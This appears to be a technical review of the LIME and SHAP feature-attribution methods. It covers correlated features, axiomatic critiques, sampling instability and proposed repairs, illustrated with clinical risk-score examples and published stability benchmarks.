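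### When features are correlated

Lundberg and Lee defined v using the likely values of the unknown features given the known ones. For instance, a patient's waist measurement helps predict their weight. Kernel SHAP, however, fills in the unknown features from the training data as if they were independent of the known ones. The original definition leads to *conditional* (also called observational) SHAP values, while Kernel SHAP's approximation leads to *interventional* ones.

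*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares interventional and conditional SHAP values on the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, when every feature is 1 and the average of each is 0. The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3. If the data are normally distributed and x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ, the conditional values are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. With perfect correlation, x₂ and x₃ both get 2.5, although their coefficients in the model are still 2 and 3.

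Conditional values can credit a feature that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received conditional credit because it correlates with the model's real inputs. Its interventional value was zero. Conditional credit can help an auditor detect that a model uses a stand-in for a feature it was supposed to ignore, but it is misleading for a doctor who wants to know which features went into the calculation.

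Interventional values have a different drawback, which LIME shares. Both methods fill in features independently, which creates impossible patients, and the risks predicted for these patients affect the explanation. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against real people but gave unbiased predictions for such artificial records, so Kernel SHAP made the models look fair.

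Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. They also show that under the conditional definition, the attributions depend on what counts as a separate feature. Suppose the patient's record lists the cough twice, under two names, and either entry is enough to reveal it. If we apply their formulas to the sickness score and treat unknown symptoms as absent, the fever's attribution changes from +1 to −1/3 and each cough entry gets +7/6, even though the patient and the scores are the same as before.

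Chen and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's inventors, reply that the choice between interventional and conditional values should depend on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's features to the average in order of SHAP value, and the predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They also used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and they found more of the 40 genes with the conditional ranking. When the aim is to explain the model itself, as it usually is with a risk score on a ward, they recommend interventional values.

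A feature does not have a single SHAP value, because the number depends on which kind of Shapley value is calculated. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate over which kind to use as ongoing, and notes that conditional values require additional modelling of how features depend on each other. A doctor cannot tell from a waterfall plot which kind it shows.

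### Do the axioms make SHAP the right explanation?

Lundberg and Lee's theorem, once corrected, shows that for a given v, only one way of dividing the total has the required properties. The properties do not determine v, and they do not establish that dividing the total gives readers what they need. The corrected result is narrower than Lundberg and Lee's view of the theorem as a strong reason for all additive methods to use SHAP values.

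Some critics question the properties. The standard ones for Shapley values include *additivity*: if a game is the sum of two others, each player's value is the sum of their values in those two. Lundberg and Lee used consistency instead, which singles out the same values. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms, and they argue that it suits additive models better than others. In their example, a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, and every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If there are two features, with values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5.

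Very different models can also share the same SHAP values. For a patient with both symptoms, a score that counts symptoms gives the same +1 and +1 as the sickness score, although losing a symptom would lower the count and raise the sickness score. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) traces this to the linearity axiom, which is closely related to additivity. It proves that with three or more players, one can alter a game so that a different ranking of the players is best by a common test, without changing any Shapley value.

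*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this ambiguity. For example, two models that use only age could both predict a 40% risk at age 60 and average 30% over the reference population. Both would then give a 60-year-old's age an attribution of +10 points. If risk around age 60 rises with age in one model and falls in the other, a user can't tell from the +10 which model they have.

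The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers every method whose attributions add up to the gap from the baseline and which, for a model without interactions, treats each feature separately. SHAP is one of these. Suppose a user wants to infer from the attribution whether the model behaves in one way or another near a case, for example whether its output rises or falls with age. For any rule the user adopts, the guaranteed rates of correct answers satisfy:

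specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

SHAP does no better than a coin toss at this task. The proof assumes that features can take many values and that the model class is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks are. It does not apply to linear models, whose SHAP values can be read correctly.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often SHAP misleads in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets. They tested whether explanations of individual cases correctly showed whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing on both tests. LIME and simple gradients (the slope of the model's output at the case) could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better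 than chance on images.

These questions have practical importance in medicine. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. They show that this inference is unsafe and recommend changing the feature and rerunning the model instead. Their objection rules out using SHAP to predict the effect of a change, but not using it to divide the gap between a prediction and the baseline among the features.

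Olivier Létoffé, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva go further and argue that SHAP values can misrepresent how important features are. Their 2026 paper, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, gives the example of a model with two features, each either 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is. If feature 1 is 0, the output is 1.5 when feature 2 is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. The prediction to explain is the one where both features are 1. Fixing feature 1 at 1 guarantees that output, so changing feature 2 alone has no effect.

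If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. The average is 1 when only feature 1 is known and 1.25 when only feature 2 is known. Feature 1 gets (0.25 − 0.25)/2 = 0, because its two contributions cancel. Feature 2 gets (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. SHAP therefore shows no bar for feature 1, even though it determines the output, and gives all the credit to feature 2, which cannot change it.

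One objection to such examples is that they are tiny and artificial. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that nobody can realistically compute exact Shapley values for the complex classifiers used in practice. That explains why the examples are small, but not how common the problem is in a hospital's model. Létoffé and colleagues have since constructed continuous models with the same defect, so the defect does not depend on yes-or-no features.

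A defender of SHAP can also argue that the calculation correctly measures what it is defined to measure. Knowing feature 2 does move the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, as long as feature 1 is unknown. The dispute is then about what "important" should mean, and the critics partly accept this. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the choice of v, not to Shapley's rule. The proposed replacement sets v to 1 if fixing the features in a coalition guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. In the example, feature 1 then gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0.

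Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from this repaired score with SHAP's on 11 datasets and found "essentially no correlation". Their results were more mixed than that, with the average overlap among the top features ranging from zero on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers. Unlike SHAP's scores, the repaired scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so a doctor could not tell from them whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, or by how much.

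The most recent objection, from Amoukou and Brunel's *Regional Explanations* (2026), applies to both methods and concerns models that use different features for different cases. Restated in medical terms, one of their models adds up two blood tests for women and two other tests for men, with all results between −1 and 1 and averaging zero. The men's tests play no part in a woman's prediction, but in half of the orders in which SHAP can add the features, a given men's test comes before the patient's sex and so still changes the expected output. If half the population is female, SHAP credits each women's test with three quarters of its value and each men's test with one quarter when it explains a woman's prediction. A men's test result of 0.8 then gets a longer bar (0.20) than a women's test result of 0.2 (0.15), although only the women's test affects her prediction.

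In 50 simulated runs of this model, Amoukou and Brunel measured what share of the top-ranked features the model actually used for the case. The share was 41% for SHAP, 53% for LIME and 50% for a global method that ignores the individual case. Their own method, R-LOCO, groups cases for which similar features matter and measures how much worse predictions become without each feature. It scored 97%, though on a type of model that suits it well. On a harder model with interactions, R-LOCO scored 67%, and SHAP and LIME both scored 44%.

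This failure comes from the baseline. SHAP compares this woman with the average person, and because that average includes men, part of the difference comes from men's tests. SHAP accounts for that difference correctly, but a doctor who wants to know which of the woman's results produced her score would be looking at the wrong bar. Sampling error and correlated features are not the cause, since the argument about SHAP holds for exact values and the features were independent.

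The table sets the two methods side by side, with the sickness score as the common example.

| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| What the bars describe | How the output varies with each component across weighted perturbations of the case | How the gap between the prediction and the baseline divides among the features |
| Do the bars add up to that gap? | Not in general | Yes |
| Features shown | A chosen number | All, unless the chart groups the smallest |
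| Perturbations with the most weight | Near-copies of the case | In Kernel SHAP, those with almost all or almost none of the case's values |
| Choices that can reverse a bar | Kernel width, how perturbations are drawn | Baseline, treatment of correlated features |
| Randomness | Random perturbations | Sampled coalitions in Kernel SHAP; none in Tree SHAP |
| Each symptom, for a patient with both | From −3 (very narrow kernel) to +1 (equal weights) | +1 against a healthy person; −0.5 if half the population has each symptom |

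## Theory: why LIME explanations vary, and what the proposed repairs change

LIME weights perturbations by their closeness to the original input, which stops distant perturbations, where the model may behave quite differently, from dominating the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that this weighting makes LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise", but it doesn't make repeated runs agree and can make them differ more. A perturbation with a weight of 0.01 barely affects the regression, so with a narrow kernel the fit depends on far fewer perturbations than LIME drew, and results based on fewer random draws vary more.

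Statisticians express this loss as an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted draws that would give about the same precision. It equals (Σw)² / Σw², where w stands for the weights. Suppose LIME keeps or removes each of d components with equal probability, and every removal multiplies the weight by q. The share of the sample that effectively counts is then:

[ (1 + q)² / (2(1 + q²)) ]ᵈ

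With ten components and 5,000 perturbations, about 3,100 perturbations effectively count at q = 0.64, but only about 30 do at q = 0.1. With LIME's default for tabular data, no weight falls below 0.41, so nearly all the perturbations count, and the weights do little harm but don't reduce the noise.

### Random draws and near-ties

LIME's explanation of a record can vary between runs even though the black-box model normally gives the same output for that record every time. Each run fits a linear surrogate to a different set of invented patients. The surrogate can't reproduce effects such as interactions between features or differences within a bin, so it fits some of these patients badly, and they change its coefficients in different ways from run to run. If the model were exactly linear in LIME's components, any large enough set of invented patients would give almost the same coefficients.

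For a table, ignoring the weights, the typical random error of a coefficient (its standard error) is roughly:

s / √(n · p · (1 − p))

Here s is the typical gap between the model's output and the surrogate's, n is the number of perturbations, and p is the share of them that include the component. If s is 5 percentage points and p is a quarter, 5,000 perturbations give an error of about 0.16 points. Halving that error takes four times as many perturbations.

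An error of 0.16 points can change which bars appear in the chart, even though it would not matter to a doctor reading a single bar. Suppose two features would have coefficients of 4.0 and 3.9 points with unlimited perturbations. LIME would put them in the wrong order in about a third of runs with 5,000 perturbations, and in about a fifth with 20,000. If the chart has room for only one of them, the doctor sees a different feature from one run to the next, although neither coefficient has moved much. If the gap were a full point, 5,000 perturbations would almost always give the right order.

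More perturbations cannot break an exact tie between patches. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) analyses a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape spans p patches, each patch gets a coefficient of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. A shape that covers eight patches therefore gives eight equal coefficients, and if the display highlights only five patches, which five appear depends on chance.

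The same paper proves that LIME's coefficients for images settle around fixed values as the sample grows. The number of perturbations that guarantees an error below ε is proportional to 1/ε², as above, and to d⁷ · e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, so the bound is too large to use for choosing a sample size.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, proposed a practical test for whether a sample is large enough. Like Lasso, their method adds components one at a time, always choosing the one most correlated with the part of the model's output that remains unexplained. At each step it compares the two leading candidates, whose estimated correlations are ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, and accepts the leader only if:

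ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > z_α · √(2v / n)

In this formula, v measures how much the difference between the two candidates varies across perturbations, and z_α is a cut-off from the normal distribution, 1.645 for a 5% risk that a repeat run would reverse the order. The factor of 2 allows for random error in both the present run and the repeat. If the gap is too small, S-LIME calculates a larger sample size and starts again:

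n′ = n · (z_α / z)²

Here z is the observed gap divided by √(2v / n). If 1,000 perturbations give a z of 0.5, the new sample size is about 10,800.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on a random forest that classified breast tumours from 30 features. They explained one case 20 times and compared the feature lists with the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of features two lists share by the number of distinct features across both. Two top-five lists that differ in one feature score 4/6, or 0.67. LIME, with 1,000 perturbations, averaged 0.61 for the top feature alone and 0.59 for the top five. S-LIME, with up to 10,000 perturbations, raised these scores to 1.0 and 0.85. The remaining disagreement came from two features with nearly equal effects.

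Zhou and colleagues' harder test used a recurrent neural network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, which gave LIME 600 features to rank. For two patients, LIME's top-five lists scored 0.26 and 0.18 for stability with 1,000 perturbations. S-LIME raised the scores to 1.0 and 0.78, but it could use up to 100,000 perturbations, and so up to 100 times as many model queries. The researchers also warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit such a network. If so, S-LIME would return the same poor approximation every time.

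S-LIME needs a cap on the sample size because two equally important features would otherwise keep it running indefinitely. A chart that marked such features as tied would describe the model better than one that ranked them.

### Weights close to zero

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traced LIME's instability on images to sample weights so small that the regression's penalty outweighs the data. LIME's default ridge penalty of 1 hardly matters when the weights add up to thousands, but it dominates when they add up to much less than 1.

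Take an image with 20 patches, each kept or hidden with equal probability. Every patch contributes a factor of 1 to the weight if LIME keeps it and q if LIME hides it, so the mean weight is:

((1 + q) / 2)ᵈ

Tan and colleagues' kernel is exp(−k / σ²), where k is the number of hidden patches and σ is the kernel width, so each hidden patch multiplies the weight by q = e^(−1/σ²). At a width of 0.5, q is e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, and the mean weight is about 0.0000014. The total weight of 5,000 perturbations is then about 0.007, while the penalty is 1. The software also includes the unaltered image, with a weight of 1, but that image gives no information about the effect of hiding a patch. The penalty therefore shrinks the coefficients to less than a thousandth of what they would be without it.

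The average of 0.007 understates the problem for a typical run, because most of it comes from rare perturbations that hide one patch or none. Only about one run in ten would include such a perturbation among its 5,000. In the other runs, a few images with two or three hidden patches determine the explanation, and these images differ from run to run. At a width of 0.25, LIME's default for images, q falls to e⁻¹⁶ and the problem gets worse.

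However, these figures depend on the distance measure. Tan and colleagues got near-zero weights by combining the software's default width with Euclidean distance, which the 2016 paper suggested for images, but LIME's documentation gives cosine distance as the default. With cosine distance and a width of 0.25, the formula in Garreau and Mardaoui gives an image with half its patches hidden a weight of about 0.5. The default 1,000 perturbations then have a total weight of about 500, which makes it reasonable for Garreau and Mardaoui to treat the penalty as negligible.

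The total weight of the perturbations also depends on how LIME draws them. In the procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues described in 2016, LIME first picks how many components to draw, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones. This produces near-copies of the original much more often. With 20 components and q = e⁻⁴, the 5,000 perturbations would have a total weight of about 4.7 instead of 0.007. The remark about robustness is therefore easier to defend for this procedure than for the one that Tan and colleagues studied.

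GLIME's repair is to build the weights into the sampling. Instead of drawing perturbations evenly and then discounting most of them, one version, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each patch with probability 1 / (1 + q) and weights all perturbations equally. At q = e⁻⁴ this probability is 98%. Both procedures approach the same explanation as the sample grows. According to Tan and colleagues' proofs, an error below ε with probability 1 − δ is guaranteed once the number of perturbations is of the order of:

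LIME: ε⁻² · d⁵ · 2⁴ᵈ · e^(4/σ²) · log(4d/δ)

GLIME-Binomial: ε⁻² · d⁵ · e^(4/σ²) · log(4d/δ)

For 20 patches, the factor of 2⁴ᵈ is about 10²⁴. (The paper's main text gives an even larger requirement for LIME, but the appendix proves this one.) Both formulas give a sufficient number of samples, but LIME may need far fewer, so their ratio doesn't measure a gain in speed. Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee, which assumes cosine distance and no penalty, has no factor that grows exponentially with the number of patches.

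In tests on 100 photographs, LIME's lists of the top 20 patches had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 at a width of 0.25, even with more than 2,000 perturbations. The two GLIME versions tested gave stable lists with 200 to 400 perturbations. When Tan and colleagues removed the weights from LIME, it became more stable at narrow widths, but removing only the penalty helped little. This suggests that LIME was unstable mainly because too few perturbations had much weight.

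GLIME-Binomial's best stability scores may come from perturbations that leave the image unchanged. With 1,024 perturbations, its Jaccard index was 0.998 at a width of 0.25, compared with 0.725 at a width of 1 and 0.661 at a width of 5. By the paper's formula, the narrowest setting hides a given patch about once in nine million draws. If the code follows that formula, there is less than a 1% chance that 1,024 perturbations of a 50-patch image include a hidden patch. A regression on identical images returns the same answer every time, but it cannot learn which patch matters.

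Another version, GLIME-Gauss, avoids this problem by adding random noise to the image instead of hiding patches, which also removes the need to choose a colour for hidden patches. With 1,024 perturbations, it scored about 0.91 at every width tested. However, its coefficients describe how the model responds to small changes in a patch, while LIME's describe how the model responds when the patch is missing, so the two can't be interpreted the same way.

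A later comparison, *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026), found that GLIME was less stable than LIME on five of six datasets and clearly better only on photographs. It ran several methods with 500 perturbations and used LIME's usual, much wider kernel for tabular data. With a wide kernel, the weights are not close to zero, so GLIME had little to correct.

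### The kernel width sets both the answer and the noise

A wider kernel reduces random error because it gives more perturbations meaningful weight in the fit. In the example with ten components, raising q from 0.1 to 0.64 increases the effective sample size from about 30 to about 3,100, which cuts the random error of a coefficient to roughly a tenth.

But the width also changes the quantity that LIME estimates. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* and *Explaining the Explainer*, both by Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), give the coefficients that LIME would reach with unlimited perturbations, so sampling noise cannot explain a difference in those coefficients between two widths. For example, raising q from 0.1 to 0.64 in the sickness score moves fever's coefficient from −2.3 to just above zero, so a hospital that widened the kernel to get steadier charts would also reverse the direction of fever's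 bar.

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui show what happens as the kernel becomes very wide. The coefficient for patch j approaches:

2 · ( E[ f | patch j present ] − E[ f ] )

This is the model's average output with the patch minus its average output without it, taken over every combination of the other patches. A doctor who wants to know which part of an X-ray affected a prediction would then be reading an average over images with about half of the X-ray hidden.

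OptiLIME, which Visani, Bagli and Chesani proposed in 2020, balances stability against fit. The user sets a minimum for how well the surrogate must fit the model, and OptiLIME searches for the kernel width that gives the most stable explanation while meeting that minimum. Zhou and colleagues point out that this does not improve stability at any given width. OptiLIME also depends on the fit score, which can be high just because the perturbations are easy to fit. Setting a minimum gives users a consistent way to choose a width, but it doesn't establish how local an explanation should be.

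A kernel width means little without its distance measure. Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, in *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*, looked for widths that make comparisons between distance measures fair. According to the documentation of an explanation library from the DEEL research project, a width not adapted to the input size leaves all similarities close to zero, which leads to poor results or invalid numbers. The library's default is 45, which suits colour images, whereas the original LIME library uses 0.25. Defaults differ even for tables. The R version of LIME uses the square root of the number of features, according to *LIME and Neighborhood*, and the Python version uses three quarters of that.

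### Choosing the perturbations differently

DLIME, which Zafar and Khan introduced in 2019, removes the random draws. It groups the real training records into clusters, uses nearest neighbours to pick the cluster that best matches the patient, and fits a linear model to the records in that cluster. If the training data and settings stay the same, so does the explanation. Because DLIME uses real records, it also avoids basing the explanation on patients who could not exist.

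Zhou and colleagues note that because DLIME uses real records, it needs access to the training data, which may contain few records near the patient. This shortage is likely to be worst for rare diseases, where a doctor might most want an explanation. DLIME gives the same explanation each time it is run on a case, but Tan and colleagues add that this explanation may not approximate the model well near that case.

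BayLIME, from 2021, keeps the random perturbations but combines them with prior beliefs about each feature's importance. In a simplified version with one feature, the reported coefficient is a weighted average:

(λ · m + W · b) / (λ + W)

Here m is the prior guess, λ is its strength, b is the estimate from the perturbations, and W is the amount of information in them. Suppose two runs estimate 0.20 and 0.30, the prior guess is 0.10, and λ equals W. BayLIME then reports 0.15 and 0.20, which halves the disagreement between the runs. But if the right answer was 0.25, both reports are now too low. Results from an earlier study of the same model might justify pulling the estimates toward the prior guess, but a doctor's beliefs about the disease would not, because the chart is supposed to show where the model disagrees with medicine.

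When LIME explains an image, a patch can have a positive coefficient in one run and a negative one in the next. SLICE, a 2024 method by Bora and colleagues, drops patches whose sign keeps changing and uses blurring to hide the remaining ones from the model. This removes the most confusing highlights, but it can also conceal interactions. A patch's sign may keep changing because the patch doesn't matter to the model, or because it raises the prediction in some combinations and lowers it in others.

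Other recent methods choose perturbations for what they will reveal. Chugh and colleagues call theirs EAGLE. It begins with ten random perturbations and fits a surrogate that records how uncertain each coefficient still is. It then generates 1,000 candidates, sends the ten most informative to the model, refits the surrogate and repeats, up to 500 queries in all. Its score for a candidate z is:

π(z) · zᵀVz

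The first factor is the usual kernel weight, which is larger for perturbations close to the case. V describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients, so the second factor is large when z tests a combination of features for which the surrogate's prediction is still uncertain. For example, if two features have always appeared together so far, EAGLE favours a perturbation that separates them.

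Chugh and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of features. Their proof assumes that the black-box model is linear apart from random noise. In practice, most of LIME's variation arises because the model is not linear. The linear surrogate's error at a chosen point is then fixed, so it does not average out like noise. Choosing sample points deliberately can therefore change which explanation the surrogate converges to, as well as how quickly it converges.

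The table gives each method's average Jaccard index for the top-five feature lists from repeated runs, over 50 cases per dataset. Tilia fits a small decision tree instead of a linear surrogate, and US-LIME prioritizes perturbations near the point where the model's decision changes.

| Method | Reoffending | Credit risk | Income | Telescope signals | Handwritten digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
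| LIME | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| GLIME | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| BayLIME | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| DLIME | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 | – | – |
| US-LIME | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Tilia | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| EAGLE | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

EAGLE ranks first on four datasets and second on the other two. BayLIME scores almost the same as LIME, as expected if its prior was weak compared with 500 perturbations. DLIME's scores are puzzling, because a method with no random step should score 1. Either something besides the perturbations changed in the comparison, such as the clusters, or the version of DLIME used was not fully deterministic.

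EAGLE's advantage also depends on counting queries instead of time. On the reoffending data, an explanation with 500 queries took EAGLE 8.2 seconds and LIME 0.11. Going by the paper's timings, LIME could process about 40,000 perturbations in 8.2 seconds, which would cut its random error to about a ninth of what it is with 500. EAGLE makes sense when each query is slow or expensive, but for a random forest on a laptop, drawing more perturbations is probably the better repair.

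*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the model's *decision boundary*, where the predicted class changes. It starts with 150 slightly altered copies of the case. For each copy, an algorithm searches for the smallest change that flips the model's prediction, then for the smallest further change that flips it back. This gives 150 pairs of points, each with one point on either side of the boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to them.

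Across 18 combinations of dataset and neural network, the average R² was between 0.83 and 0.91 for the four versions of ABLE and 0.50 for both LIME and GLIME. But Khadka and colleagues tested each method on points from its own kind of neighbourhood, and ABLE's was very small. A straight line usually fits a small region better than a large one, so some of the difference may come from the choice of test points. The methods' stability scores were closer, at 0.90 to 0.93 for ABLE, 0.88 for LIME and 0.90 for GLIME. These scores compare a case's explanation with that of a slightly altered copy, so they mainly measure input stability.

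Three versions of ABLE need access to the model's internal gradients, which a hospital may not have for a system it purchased. The fourth only needs to query the model, but it took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME. ABLE also explains something different from LIME. For a patient with a predicted risk of 5%, the nearest point where the model would switch to "high risk" may represent a very different patient. The features that matter at that point show what would change the decision, but they may not be the ones that account for the 5%.

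### Why a fixed seed does not help

The easiest way to make LIME's explanations repeatable is to fix its *random seed*, the number from which the computer generates its random draws. With the same seed, model, case and settings, LIME draws the same perturbations and returns the same chart.

Fixing the random seed hides the variation without making the chart more accurate. In the earlier example, with long-run coefficients of 4.0 and 3.9, a third of all runs put the two features in the wrong order. A fixed seed repeats one run, and if that run has the wrong order, the doctor sees the wrong order every time. The doctor also no longer sees the order change between runs, which was the only visible sign that it was uncertain. Another hospital using the same model with a different seed may show its doctors the opposite order.

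A fixed seed is still useful for keeping records, because an auditor can reproduce the exact chart that a doctor saw. But for tables, the user sets the seed when creating the explainer, and each explanation uses the next numbers in the sequence. Two charts for the same patient from the same explainer can therefore differ, although restarting the program reproduces both. For images, LIME's documentation describes a separate seed for dividing the picture into patches. Unless the user sets it, the software picks one at random between 0 and 1,000, so the patches may change between runs.

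An analyst who wants to know how far to trust a chart should run LIME with many different seeds instead of fixing one. The spread of each coefficient across runs shows its random error, and the average over ten runs of 5,000 perturbations is about as precise as a single run of 50,000. BayesLIME, a 2021 method distinct from the similarly named BayLIME, estimates this uncertainty from one run and reports a range for each feature. Readers can use the ranges to see when two features are too close to rank, which they can't learn from a fixed seed or a single bar.

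### Does SHAP escape the problem?

Kernel SHAP's values also vary between runs whenever it has to sample coalitions. It avoids the problem with near-zero weights that Tan and colleagues studied, because it draws samples according to their weights, as GLIME does, and has no regularization penalty.

SHAP's remaining sampling error, like much of LIME's, comes from interactions between features in the model. For the invented cardiac patient, age received between +20 and +32 points of credit across the six possible orders of joining, with an average of +26 and a standard deviation of 4.8. If the features did not interact, age would receive the same credit in every order, and even a small sample would give the exact value. With the interactions, an estimate from ten randomly chosen orders would typically be off by about 1.5 points, and one from 100 orders by about 0.5. Kernel SHAP uses a regression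 instead of sampling whole orders, but its error also shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

A doctor cannot detect this error by adding up the bars, because Kernel SHAP forces them to sum to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction, however few coalitions it has sampled. If the value for age is too high, the values for the other features are too low by the same total.

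When a table has few features, Kernel SHAP may not need to sample. By default, the SHAP library evaluates up to 2,048 coalitions plus two more for each feature, which is enough to cover every coalition of the 11 features in the heart-disease model. With 12 features there are 4,096 coalitions, which exceeds the default limit, so the library samples them.

The baseline is another source of variation. Analysts often use a random subset of the training data as reference patients, because using all of it would be slow. Suppose systolic pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg and the model adds half a point of risk per mmHg. The average pressure of 100 reference patients will typically differ from the full training average by 2 mmHg, which shifts the bar for blood pressure by 1 point. Evaluating every coalition does not remove this error, but reusing the same reference patients keeps it the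 same in every run.

Tree SHAP comes closest to avoiding this instability, because it gives the same values on every run if the model and any reference data are fixed. It calculates those values exactly, which removes the sampling error that a fixed random seed only hides. Someone must still choose a baseline and decide how to treat correlated features, and the values can change when a hospital retrains the model on new patients. Tree SHAP also works only on tree-based models, so a hospital can't use it to explain a neural network.

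*Provably Stable Feature Rankings with SHAP and LIME* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) addresses sampling error in both methods. S-LIME, which Hooker co-developed, tests only the two leading candidates at each step and does not correct for the number of comparisons. Goldwasser and Hooker use multiple-testing methods to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the top K features are in the right order. They can also check how many of the top ranks are reliable in SHAP values that an analyst has already computed by sampling. The analyst could then show a doctor only the first three features if the order of the fourth and fifth is uncertain.

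The "right order" here means the order that unlimited sampling would give with the same settings. LIME and SHAP could still consistently give fever bars of opposite sign in the sickness score. Near-ties also still need many samples, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Features that differ by 0.1 points take about 100 times as many samples to separate as features that differ by a full point.

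## Computer experiments: how much explanations vary in practice

A doctor who reruns LIME on the same patient may get nearly the same chart or a noticeably different one. Researchers have measured these differences by repeating an explanation with nothing changed, by altering the input slightly, and by altering the settings, the data or the model. Differences between identical runs are sampling error, but explanations of two different models may both be right even if they differ.

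### The same input, run again

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) created data in which they knew which features mattered for each record. A decision tree sorted records with eight features into six groups, and within each group only three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, took one record from each group, ran LIME 100 times on each, and counted how often each feature appeared in the top three.

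The top three features varied somewhat between runs. More seriously, LIME mostly picked the features that the tree used to sort records into groups across runs, even for records whose labels depended on other features. When Zhang and colleagues drew the perturbations for one such record from a range one tenth as wide, LIME found the three correct features. Results were similar for a second model, built from boosted trees, although one of the sorting features still appeared with the narrower range.

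LIME selects the features that sort records into groups because many perturbations from the wider range land in other groups, where different rules apply, and these features explain much of the difference between those perturbations. Using more perturbations would make LIME's explanation more repeatable but no more specific to the record.

Zhang and colleagues got steadier results on real data about reoffending. They had no access to COMPAS, a commercial system that scores the risk that a defendant will commit another crime, so they trained a random forest to imitate its risk labels. They ran LIME 50 times on each of two high-risk defendants, and it consistently chose the same five features: juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age.

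One reason given for trusting the two defendants' explanations was that both listed the same five features. This is weak evidence, because LIME had also given similar lists for artificial records that needed different ones. The agreement between repeated runs is better evidence, but it shows only that sampling error was small.

In a test on newsgroup posts, LIME picked "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time for one post about cryptography, but mostly uninformative words for another. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model's credibility varies from post to post. The uninformative words may equally be an accurate description of the classifier, which had common words among its inputs and may have relied on them. The classifier's own word weights would show whether it did.

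*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two scores for repeated runs, each from 0 to 100. The *Variables Stability Index* is the average share of features that two runs have in common. Two five-feature charts that differ in one feature score 80 on this index and 0.67 on the stricter Jaccard index. The *Coefficients Stability Index* compares the lengths of the bars by putting a confidence interval around each coefficient and measuring how often the intervals for the same feature overlap between runs.

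If the first index is low, the doctor may see different features next time, whereas if only the second is low, the same features will appear with bars of different lengths. Very imprecise coefficients can score as well on the second index as precise ones, because two correctly calculated 95% confidence intervals for the same quantity overlap more than 99% of the time, whether LIME used 500 perturbations or 50,000.

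Visani and colleagues also applied LIME to a credit-scoring model with 100 features. Nearly all the bars in the explanation were short and about equally long, so they gave little basis for ranking the features. They attribute this to LIME's kernel, which gives near and distant perturbations almost the same weight when there are many features.

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, compared LIME and Kernel SHAP using LEAF, their software framework for evaluating explanations. They explained 100 cases 50 times each, for four datasets and six types of classifier, and used the Jaccard index to measure how much the lists of the top four and top eight features overlapped between repeats. Kernel SHAP was slightly more stable than LIME on average, but both methods gave unstable lists for some cases.

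On a ten-feature dataset about drug use, SHAP returned exactly the same values every time because it could evaluate every coalition. LIME was highly stable on that dataset only for linear and logistic classifiers, and when the chart showed more features. However, some of the overlap between longer lists is unavoidable. Any two lists of eight features out of ten share at least six, so their Jaccard index is at least 0.6 even if LIME chooses features at random.

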